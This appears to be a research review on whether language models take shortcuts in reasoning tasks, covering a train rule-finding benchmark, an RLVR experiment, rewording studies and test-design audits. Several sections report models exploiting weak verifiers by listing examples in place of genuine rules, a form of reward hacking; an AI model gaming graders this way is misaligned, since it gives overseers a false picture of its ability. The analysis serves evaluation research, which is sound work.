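The leaderboard adds many models to the original 14 and makes the RLVR explanation look less complete. It has 56 entries, counting each effort setting separately, and OpenAI's models account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts, or 97%. Most of the other entries are reasoning models, including versions of Gemini, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and their developers very probably used RLVR or something close to it. Apart from OLMo-3.1, no model from outside OpenAI took more than three shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took none, although it failed to find a genuine rule in about 420 tasks.

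How OpenAI trained certain models therefore seems to matter more than RLVR in general. Those models included some larger and older ones. The older o3-mini took 140 shortcuts, while its successor o4-mini took 6 with almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini took none with 66% accuracy, while GPT-5 mini at medium effort took 32 with 68% accuracy. Better reasoning can't explain these drops. OpenAI may have fixed a verifier, changed its training problems or trained the models not to exploit graders, but we can't tell which from the outputs.

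The leaderboard has no Claude models, and its newest OpenAI entry is GPT-5.4 mini, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of December 2026. *ALBI* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on slightly older ones. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 30 standard rule-finding tasks, using a system that tests each proposed rule and returns the result to the model. All three solved every task. The study checked only whether the rules fitted the given examples, so lists of those examples could in principle have passed. Long lists are unlikely, though, because the solutions averaged fewer than three clauses, about as many as those of Popper, a conventional rule-finding program. The study also includes versions of the tasks with neutral names, but these rename predicates, whereas isomorphic verification renames objects.

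No independent group appears to have repeated the shortcut counts so far. OpenAI will soon withdraw the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which leaves little time to repeat the counts on them. GPT-OSS 120B is a better subject for future work because it took 57 shortcuts at medium effort, and anyone with enough computing power can download it, rerun the test and examine its internals.

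### The training experiment

To test whether a weak verifier can cause shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 checkpoint on SLR-Bench. The checkpoint had been through the first two stages of training but not RLVR. Both copies then went through the standard OLMo-3 RLVR procedure for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from extensional verification, which accepts lists, and the other's came from isomorphic verification, which rejects them.

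The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. In the run with the extensional reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. If each answer earned either 0 or 10, that would mean about 35% of the answers were shortcuts. In the run with the isomorphic reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

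This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o differ in many ways, but the two copies started with the same weights and had the same kind of training, so the verifier is by far the most likely cause of the gap. The experiment shows that rewarding answers for extensional correctness can teach a model to depend on object names, and that closing the loophole can prevent this. The copies diverged late, which also fits the idea that a model has to produce the list by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

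The released OLMo-3 7B model is a useful comparison, although the researchers do not present it as one. It comes from the same line of training, but its RLVR stage used mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. It took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, despite having plenty of opportunity, since its accuracy was only 12%. This suggests that shortcuts depend on whether the verifier accepts lists on tasks like these, and that RLVR alone does not cause them.

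Helff and colleagues report one run for each verifier, so the divergence might come earlier or later in a repeat, or with a larger model. The near-zero gap in the isomorphic run is also partly a result of the setup, because a list earned no reward there and the gap measures only shortcuts that depend on names.

A bigger problem is generalising from this experiment to OpenAI's models. The 7B model learned to list trains by practising on train problems with a verifier that accepted lists. GPT-5 nano may never have trained on such problems, in which case the shortcut must have transferred from other tasks, such as writing programs that pass their tests by storing the expected answers. The experiment did not test for such transfer. A direct test would be to train a model on coding tasks with a leaky verifier and then give it the train problems. Helff and colleagues also acknowledge that they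 studied only one kind of task, and that shortcuts in mathematics or causal reasoning might behave differently.

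## If rewording a problem changes the answer, was the model using a shortcut?

A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model used a shortcut. Helff and colleagues rechecked an answer that the model had already given, so a failure after the renaming could only mean that the answer depended on names. Most researchers who study rewording ask the model again instead. If the new answer differs, the model may have relied on a shortcut that stopped working after the rewording. But it may also have made a random slip, found the new version harder, or correctly answered a question whose meaning had changed by accident. None of the main studies rules out all of these explanations.

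### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the best-known study of this kind, though its models are long out of date. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. They filled in every template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Changing only the names is an invariance test. Changing the numbers also changes the right answer, but not the steps needed to reach it.

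Most models did worse on the new sets. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% on the original questions to an average of 82.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The strongest models scored about the same as before; GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. The researchers nevertheless suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

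In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's original score as exact, when a score on 100 questions is itself uncertain. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 new sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the original score is 12 standard errors above it. But if the original questions are just one more set of the same kind, the original score is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which could easily be luck.

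The critics preferred a test that treats both scores as uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that, on the critics' assumptions, their results are not statistically significant. The critics' test is probably too cautious, because it treats the two sets as unrelated samples even though each new question has an original counterpart. Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, fell from 53% to 41.4%, a drop of 3.3 standard deviations that is hard to attribute to chance. However, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which can make results look more certain than they are.

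Even a real drop could have several causes. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new ones, but all 25 answered the same 100 originals, so one slightly easy set could have raised most of their scores. The new questions also had more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the better models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly, but the weaker models may have found the arithmetic harder. Finally, the researchers suggest that some models may have seen the original questions in training, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a shortcut.

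### What later studies found

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) gave nine models true mathematical theorems, each in a standard form and in about six rewordings, and asked whether each statement was true or false. One rewording turns "√x ≥ 0" into "0 ≤ √x". Across 50 theorems, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86.0% of the questions correctly but got every version right for only half the theorems.

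*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 groups of simple logic questions, each with a base question and four reworded versions. In the contrapositive version, for example, "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the groups. Putting the question in the passive voice barely hurt performance, while the contrapositive hurt it most.

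For *LGMT* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues took three logic benchmarks that pair each English problem with a formula, applied laws of logic to the formulas, and had a language model translate the results back into English. Six models then judged whether each problem's conclusion was true, false or unknown. Each model was tested on 3,091 pairs of original and altered problems. Depending on the model, the two answers differed in 20.8% to 29.4% of the pairs.

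Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made a simpler change to multiple-choice questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model can no longer succeed just by recognising the right answer and has to reject all the other options. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and some did worse than guessing. It fell much less for recent models trained for reasoning.

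*InvariantBench* (Wasi, Khan and colleagues) reports the most dramatic figures, but they are hard to interpret. It tested 15 models on 1,200 problems, each written in four equivalent forms. Most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, while the best model managed over 48% and people over 98%. Yet rewording lowered the accuracy of strong models by only 1% to 5%. If "fully consistent" means right on all four forms, a model that scores below 5% makes at least one mistake on more than 95% of the problems, so its average accuracy must be below about 76%. Either most of the models were fairly inaccurate even before rewording, or "fully consistent" means something stricter.

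*Humanity's First Exam* is the only one of these studies to include the newest models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% on the strictest measure, which requires four correct runs on every question in a group.

| Study | Model | Accuracy | Right on every version | Versions |
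|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Thomas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | About 7 |
| Thomas and Thomas | DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | About 7 |
| Gu and Chen | GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% | 5 |
| Gu and Chen | o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 2 |
| Kelly and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 4, with four runs each |
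| Kelly and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4, with four runs each |

The accuracy column covers only the original wording in the studies by Gu and Chen and by Zhou and colleagues, but all versions in the other two. The number of versions also differs, so the rows are not directly comparable.

Newer models are generally more consistent. On Kelly and colleagues' measure, OpenAI's flagship rose from 83.4% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra), and Anthropic's from 49.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) to 73.7% (Claude Fable 5.2). Small models still do badly, with GPT-6 Luna at 25.6%. But in Gu and Chen's test, the older o4-mini was more consistent than GPT-5.4, which scored 86.6% whether its reasoning mode was on or off. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) also reports substantial drops among advanced models after logically equivalent rewording.

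### Random error

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all eight versions of a problem right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each problem correctly on every attempt, however the problem is worded. If a tester gives it eight versions of each problem, it will be wrong at least once on about 57% of problems. The same would happen if the tester gave it one wording eight times. A tester therefore needs to repeat one prompt as many times as there are versions and use the result as the baseline.

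Asking each question eight times without rewording it distinguishes two kinds of model that have the same 90% accuracy. One has a 10% chance of error on any question, so it gets eight out of eight on 43% of problems. The other is always right on 90% of problems and always wrong on the rest, so it gets eight out of eight on 90% of them. If both models get eight out of eight on 43% of problems when the wording varies, rewording has lowered the second model's figure but has not changed the first's.

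In Kelly and colleagues' results, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent from run to run, it would get a question right four times in a row 84% of the time (0.956⁴). It did so 93.8% of the time, so it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. For 80.5% of the groups of four related questions, it got every question right on all four tries. That is close to the 77.4% (0.938⁴) expected if failures were independent across the four questions, so failing one question is only weak evidence that the model will fail a closely related one. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. This looks more like scattered weak spots than a missing skill, although a shortcut that works on three of the four questions would look the same.

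Thomas and Thomas set the most careful baseline. They first repeated the standard wording at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and the answers almost never changed. They also considered only the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the standard wording, so differences in basic ability could not explain the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 still got at least one rewording wrong for 18 of these theorems, and DeepSeek V3 did for 2.

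A near-zero baseline at temperature 0 can be misleading, however. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 51% and "false" 49%. At temperature 0 it will answer "true" every time the same prompt is repeated, but even a tiny edit may change the answer to "false". Repeating the prompt doesn't reveal how close the two probabilities are.

For this reason, Thomas and Thomas also ran each version eight times at temperature 0.7, so that a model's uncertainty would show up as different answers across runs. They counted a failure as systematic if the model got a rewording right in at most two of the eight runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had systematic failures on 35.4% of the theorems it knew in the standard wording, compared with 37.5% for failures of any kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Random error therefore explains little of the failure rate for these two models. Thomas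 and Thomas left the study's two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, out of this check because they don't offer a usable temperature setting.

The same researchers showed that random error can still distort comparisons between models. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all its questions, which kept its accuracy the same but removed any link between versions of the same theorem. The spread between the most and least consistent models was 40 points in the shuffled data and 32 points in the real data. Differences in accuracy alone can therefore produce a large gap in consistency.

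Other studies have weaker baselines. de Zarzà and colleagues included the unchanged prompt among their eight edits to measure random variation, but they ran each version only once, at temperature 0.7, and did not subtract that variation from their main scores. Their least stable model, gpt-oss-20b, kept its score within 0.05 in only 27% of cases. It is unclear how much of this instability the edits caused, because the study used only 19 problems and ran each version once. Gu and Chen used temperature 0 where they could, as did Zhou and colleagues, but neither group reports a repeated-prompt baseline among its main results.

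### Harder, ambiguous or faulty versions

Two questions can have the same answer but differ in difficulty. In one of Gu and Chen's groups, the base version gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks about the ground, which takes one step to answer. The contrapositive version gives the rule that dry ground means no rain, so answering takes the extra step of inferring that rain means wet ground. GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right only 72.4% of the time. Random error cannot explain the overall result, since a model that was 98.9% accurate on every version would get about 95% of the groups entirely right (0.989⁵), not the observed 60.3%. But a model that reasons validly and sometimes fails at an extra step could produce the same result.

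To control for difficulty, a tester can give both versions to people, as Gardner and colleagues did with their contrast sets. The tester can also count how many of the model's answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. If the new version is simply harder, the first kind of change will be common and the second rare. Random error should produce about as many of each when accuracy stays the same.

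People also get easy questions wrong more often than one might expect. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the first question in each group, without calculators or other tools. On the questions kept in the final test, individual accuracy was 90.8%, and all four people were right on only 86 of 136. These figures overstate human accuracy because the researchers had removed every question that more than one person got wrong. They also reflect agreement among people rather than one person's consistency, since nobody answered all four related questions. The figure of over 98% from Wasi and colleagues comes closer to measuring that consistency, and it suggests that people are much more consistent than models on at least some tasks.

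A model's answer can also change because the problem is ambiguous. The statement "√x ≥ 0 for every real number x" is true in Lean, the proof-checking language that Thomas and Thomas relied on, because Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0. In ordinary school mathematics, √x has no real value when x is negative, so a model could reasonably reject the statement. If the prompt doesn't specify the convention, a small change of wording might change the model's answer. An evaluator can address this by stating the convention and checking whether the inconsistency disappears.

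Ambiguity might explain a strange result in Gu and Chen's study. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was fully consistent on 92% of the groups that test words such as "all" and "some". With reasoning on, this fell to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times. Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong and call the behaviour overcautious. But "all unicorns have horns" implies "some unicorns have horns" only if there are unicorns, and logic textbooks differ on whether to assume that. If the disputed questions contain inferences like this one, some of the model's answers may be defensible. A logician who had not seen the answer key could check whether the questions have more than one reasonable answer.

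Sometimes rewording a problem changes its correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one wrong. When Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of their own rewordings that changed a logical connective, they found mistakes in seven. The language model that wrote the rewordings had turned one-way statements into "if and only if" statements, some of which are false. Removing the faulty items lowered the failure rate for this kind of rewording from 22% to about 11%.

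One simple proposed way to find faulty rewordings is to flag any that most models fail after getting the standard version right. In the MathCheck benchmark, this flagged four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of problems. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among the four models compared, because it had been giving the expected answers to the faulty questions.

If most models share a shortcut, they will all fail the rewording that exposes it, and this check will flag the item the tester most wants to keep. Kelly and colleagues describe a spatial puzzle where 15 of 18 models failed the same version, although a human audit had found nothing wrong with it. When models agree like this, a person has good reason to review the item before deciding whether to delete it.

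### Unusual wording and distraction

A model may also answer incorrectly because it has rarely seen the wording. One of Gu and Chen's questions is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Few people write like that. They use the passive voice as a control for surface changes, but passive sentences are common, so they do not control for unusual wording. A better control would be an equally clumsy question with no negation, such as "Is it the case that it is true that cats are mammals?" If the model gets this right and the negated version wrong, the negation probably caused the error.

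Renaming the terms in a problem also changes several things at once. Models read text as tokens, and a rare or invented name may split into several tokens where a common word is one. Replacing "social media application" with "property P" removes the familiar meaning, changes the tokens and makes the sentence more abstract. A tester can separate these effects by using several sets of replacement names, including ordinary words similar in length and frequency to the originals. If the model fails only with strange names, the unfamiliar text is the more likely cause, but if it fails with every set, it probably depended on the original words.

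Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested distraction with a second set of questions, GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study on these questions.

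Some of the added clauses are easy to misread. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. A reader who assumes the condition matters may well leave out the donated items, as two OpenAI models did. But ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation for two small models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. When shown eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause, Llama3-8B did not improve and a Phi-3 model got slightly worse.

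A fair control for distraction is to add a clause of the same length that nobody would use in the calculation, such as a remark about the weather. If any extra clause lowers accuracy, the model is easily distracted. If only clauses with numbers that look relevant lower it, the model may be following a rule of thumb such as "use every number in the question". In the kiwi question, the answer of 185 supports the second explanation, because the rule predicts exactly that number, while a random slip could have produced any number. The specific wrong answer is often better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy.

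The best recent data come from Kelly and colleagues, who had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers from all 18 models. A second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. In only 8%, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. Those cases look like shortcuts, while most of the others do not. However, this test deliberately includes many pictures, and shortcuts may be more common in purely verbal tasks.

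### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence has not forgotten their grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may have an ability and still fail a test of it because of limits on how it can use or show that ability.

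Test conditions can limit how well models do in rewording studies. Thomas and Thomas allowed most of their models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, only 20 tokens of output. This is enough to write "TRUE" or "FALSE" but not to work through the problem, so the test provides little evidence of how these models reason when they can write out their steps. When Gu and Chen turned on GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mode, the share of fully correct groups rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. Many of its earlier failures therefore came from the test conditions and did not show that the model was unable to do the logic.

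The distinction is meaningless if people can use it to explain away any failure. Someone who blames performance should name the obstacle and show that the failures disappear without it, as many of GPT-5.4-mini's did. An occasional right answer is not enough. On *Humanity's First Exam*, even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got at least one right answer in about 99% of the groups when it had 16 attempts at each. With that many attempts, a model can easily get one right by luck, especially when a question has only a few plausible answers.

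Success does not prove that a model has an ability any more than failure proves that it lacks one, which is why testers look for shortcuts. For anyone who relies on a model's answers, its performance is what counts. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) accordingly treats drops in performance after rewording as a robustness problem.

 

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a much stronger claim: if an irrelevant edit changes the meaning of a model's output, the apparent reasoning "surely reflects data-induced regularities rather than logical inference". "Surely" is too strong, because getting a double negative wrong doesn't show that all of a person's other inferences were fake, and the same is true of a model.

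### Does inconsistency show pattern matching?

Zhou and colleagues similarly infer that current models "approximate logical reasoning through pattern matching" and do not perform robust inference based on a problem's structure. Their main evidence is that answers changed most often when the researchers renamed objects or properties (33.1% of pairs) or altered the conclusion (33.8%). Answers changed in only 16.3% of pairs when they edited the premises, such as by reordering them.

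The result for altered conclusions is weak evidence, because some of the edits are questionable. One edit uses "or" to add a false statement to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". In formal logic, the longer sentence has the same truth value as the original. But the task is to judge what follows from the premises, and the premises don't mention multiplication. If they show that the original conclusion is false, a model using only the premises could reasonably answer "unknown" to the longer version. Zhou and colleagues would count that answer as a reasoning defect.

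Their audit would probably not catch this. GPT-5.4 screened 360 of the reported inconsistencies and flagged 54, and people then checked only those 54. They found four faulty translations, and the audit also turned up one error in reading a model's output, for a reported false alarm rate of 1.4%. The screening checked whether the new English text matched the altered formula, but not whether a careful reader could interpret the question differently or whether the benchmark's formula had matched the original English text.

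The renaming result is more informative. In one example, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text summarisation system true, but switched to "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words. This suggests the words themselves affected its answer. People show a similar effect in the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Most incorrectly test a rule about letters and numbers, but do much better when a rule of the same form concerns the legal drinking age. Psychologists disagree about why, but few would conclude that people cannot reason.

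The data therefore support the narrower claim that familiar words affect these six models' answers on logic problems. They do not show whether the words replace the reasoning or help it. When Zhou and colleagues added examples with step-by-step solutions to the prompt, GPT-5.2's rate of changed answers fell from 26.8% to 18.6%, which suggests that some of the failures come from the test conditions.

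A better test would choose new words that make the wrong answer sound right. For instance, the premises could imply that all whales are fish, and the question could be whether a particular whale is a fish. A model that relies on word associations should answer no, while one that only has trouble with unfamiliar wording should wrongly answer yes to some questions and no to others. McCoy and colleagues designed their sentence pairs on the same principle.

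## What does passing an invariance test rule out?

Passing an invariance test rules out only the shortcuts that the tester's change would have broken. An answer that passes isomorphic verification doesn't depend on the trains' names, but it may still depend on something else that a genuine rule wouldn't depend on.

### A list that survives renaming

Take an invented task with four trains, each with one car. The attributes are ones that SLR-Bench uses.

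| Train | Colour of its car | Length | Wall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | long | railing | eastbound |
| train1 | red | short | full | eastbound |
| train2 | blue | long | full | westbound |
| train3 | green | short | railing | westbound |

A genuine rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in full:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red), car_len(C, long), has_wall(C, railing).
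eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red), car_len(C, short), has_wall(C, full).
```

Prolog treats the two lines as alternatives, so a train is eastbound if it fits either description. The two lines still list the two eastbound trains, by description instead of by name. They label all four trains correctly before and after the renaming, because it leaves the colours, lengths and walls unchanged.

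A model could use this trick on most SLR-Bench tasks. The hidden rule decides each label from the train's attributes, so an eastbound train and a westbound train never have identical descriptions. Helff and colleagues prompt the model for the rule with the fewest conditions, but their checker tests only whether a rule fits every eastbound train and no westbound one. Some of the answers counted as correct in the renaming study could therefore be lists of descriptions. Helff and colleagues don't report any, and such lists would be easy to spot. On the hardest tasks, a list would have to describe 16 trains, while the hidden rule has only five conditions.

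New trains would expose the list. Suppose the tester adds a train whose car is red and long with a full wall. The genuine rule correctly classifies it as eastbound, but the list classifies it as westbound because it fits neither of the list's descriptions. With two lengths and two kinds of wall, red cars come in four kinds, and the list covers two of them. It would classify a random new eastbound train correctly half the time, and ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

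The list fails sooner when trains are longer. With five colours, there are 20 kinds of car and 8,000 possible three-car trains (20³), of which 3,904 include a red car. A list of 16 full descriptions covers at most 0.4% of the trains with a red car. The tester can make as many new trains as needed with the benchmark's generator.

| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains | New trains |
|---|---|---|---|
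| List of names | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| List of descriptions | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Genuine rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Testing on new cases is standard in inductive logic programming, the field that the train task comes from. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes the field's goal as finding rules that generalise the examples and can be used to predict the labels of unseen ones. Some of the field's programs start from an overly specific rule, much like one line of the list above, and then try to generalise it, a step that a model skips when it answers with a list of descriptions.

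A model can fail on new trains without having taken a shortcut, because two genuine rules can fit the same few trains and disagree about others. On the basic tier of SLR-Bench, the generator limits this ambiguity by making each westbound train a near copy of an eastbound one that differs only in the features the hidden rule uses. On the higher tiers, it draws the trains independently. A tester could deal with the ambiguity by using only new trains that get the same label from every short rule that fits the original examples.

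Testing on new trains also misses some shortcuts. If a flaw in the generator made every red car long, new trains from the same generator could not show whether a rule relied on colour or length. Similarly, new pictures made in the old way did not reveal that the network was sorting stars and moons by position.

### Checking a set of tests against a list of shortcuts

Since each test misses some shortcuts, a tester needs a way to judge whether a planned set of tests is enough. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, propose an audit for this that doesn't require running a model. The tester lists candidate policies, meaning fixed ways of answering, and says which of them have the property of interest. The property is identifiable exactly when no two policies that differ in it give the same results on all the tests. In symbols, if O is the set of tests and τ(h) is 1 when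 policy h has the property and 0 when it doesn't, then for every pair of candidates h and h′:

τ(h) ≠ τ(h′) implies h(o) ≠ h′(o) for at least one test o in O

If two policies differ in the property but give the same results, any verdict based on those results will be the same for both, and so wrong for one. If no such pair exists, policies that give the same results also match on the property, so the tester can look up the correct verdict from the results.

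In the trains example, the candidates are the list of names, the list of descriptions and the genuine rule, and the property to identify is whether a candidate is a genuine rule. The original and renamed trains can't identify this property, because the list of descriptions and the genuine rule both pass on both sets. Adding enough new trains makes the property identifiable.

Luo and colleagues tried the audit on short logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. Each problem has three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with an edit that leaves it unchanged. The model answers with A, B or C, and these letters can be assigned to the three answers in six ways. The tester either lets the model write a letter or compares the probabilities it gives to the three letters. Comparing probabilities requires more than strict black-box access. This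 gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 tests per problem. The ideal policy passes all 36, and Luo and colleagues list six faulty policies.

| Policy | What it does | Test that first separates it from the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Answers correctly in all 36 tests | |
| Inertia | Repeats its original answer after any edit | Answer-changing edit |
| Fixed letter | Always gives the same letter | Answer-changing edit |
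| Scoring-only success | Updates its answer only when the tester compares probabilities | Answer-changing edit |
| Any-edit reactor | Changes its answer after any edit | Harmless edit |
| Generated-only failure | Correct when it writes a letter, wrong when the tester compares probabilities | Second way of reading the answer |
| Letter-dependent shortcut | Updates correctly only under some letter assignments | Other letter assignments |

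Luo and colleagues describe the generated-only failure as the model being wrong when it writes a letter. The table gives the reverse, which is the only version that fits their counts.

With just the original question, one letter assignment and written answers, all seven policies give the correct answer, including the fixed-letter policy, whose letter happens to be the right one. Adding the answer-changing edit splits the policies into two groups, because three of them keep their old answer. Adding the harmless edit puts the any-edit reactor in a third group.

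Reading the answer in both ways separates the generated-only failure from the ideal policy, and the scoring-only success from the two policies that never update, which gives five groups. Using all six letter assignments separates the remaining pairs, so each of the seven policies has its own pattern of results. If the tester drops any one of these four additions, at least one faulty policy looks ideal again.

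The tester doesn't need all 36 tests. To find the smallest sufficient set, the tester takes each pair of policies that differ in the property and lists the tests on which their results differ. A set of tests is sufficient if it includes at least one test from each list. Such a set is called a hitting set. In the train example, the genuine rule and the list of names differ on renamed trains and on new trains, while the genuine rule and the list of descriptions differ only on new trains. The test on new trains is in both lists, so it is sufficient by itself.

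Two tests are enough for the seven policies, and 26 pairs work. In every pair, one test uses an answer-changing edit and a written answer, and the other uses a harmless edit and compares probabilities. The first test also uses a letter assignment other than the default, so each pair still uses all four additions.

### What the audit found in real models, and what it can't guarantee

Luo and colleagues also ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 48 problems. The models answered 62% of the original questions correctly. Only 32% still counted as correct when the models also had to answer correctly after the answer-changing edit and keep their answer after the harmless one. A second set of 24 problems with a different vocabulary gave almost the same figures, 65% and 33%.

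Much of this gap could come from requiring more right answers, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. A model with an independent 62% chance of getting each question right would answer both the original and the answer-changing version correctly only 38% of the time (0.62²), and requiring a correct answer to the harmless edit as well would lower that further.

A pilot with 24 other problems is more informative. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after 92% of the harmless edits but updated it correctly after only 17% of the answer-changing ones. An invariance test alone would have shown a 92% pass rate and missed the failures to update.

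The pilot doesn't show why the models failed to update. The new correct answer was always "unknown", so a reluctance to give that answer would look the same as inertia. The harmless edits also differed in form from the others, adding an unrelated fact rather than replacing a relevant one. When the models wrote their answers, they had only eight tokens, which left no room for working, so models that reason at length might do much better.

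The audit's guarantee covers only the policies that the tester listed in advance. If the only candidates for the train task had been the list of names and the genuine rule, the audit would have found renaming sufficient. Adding the list of descriptions changes that verdict, even though the model and its answers stay the same. The pairs of tests for the seven policies have the same limit, since an eighth policy could pass both tests in a pair and fail the other 34. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that more policies may need more tests.

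Nobody can list every possible shortcut, so the audit can't show that a model takes none. But it makes the tester's assumptions explicit, so a critic can name a missing policy and check whether the tests would catch it.

### How many passes are enough?

The seven policies are deterministic, so each always responds the same way to the same test. Real models may take a shortcut only occasionally, so a few passes prove little even when the test is good.

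If a model fails a test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials in about one attempt out of twenty, yet it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

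The rule gives upper limits for some of the zeros in the renaming study. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, so the upper limit on its shortcut rate is about 0.3% for that mix of tasks. The hard tier had 250 of those tasks, so the limit there is about 1.2%. Only about 30 of Ministral-3 14B's answers could have been shortcuts, so the true rate among such answers could be almost 10%.

The trials must be independent. Suppose a tester takes ten problems and writes 30 versions of each. If a model that fails one version of a problem tends to fail them all, the tester has closer to ten trials than 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%. Luo and colleagues therefore treat all the tests of one problem as repeated measurements and calculate their error bars across problems rather than individual tests.

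The limit also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. Three hundred clean results on school arithmetic provide no evidence about the failure rate on legal questions, or on arithmetic with unusual wording if the sample had none.

Running more trials doesn't help if the test can't detect the shortcut. An answer that just lists descriptions would pass 300 renamings as easily as one. The rule of three would then correctly put its failure rate under renaming below 1% (it is actually zero), even though the answer still uses the shortcut.

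### Invariance without the intended reasoning

Developers can also make a system invariant without making it reason as the task intended, for example by averaging its predictions over edited inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, studied models that judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Each input ended with the user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. The user's opinion should not affect the judgement, but models tend to agree with it.

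The method makes a version of the input with each opinion, runs the model on all of them, and takes a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ wₛ M(xₛ)

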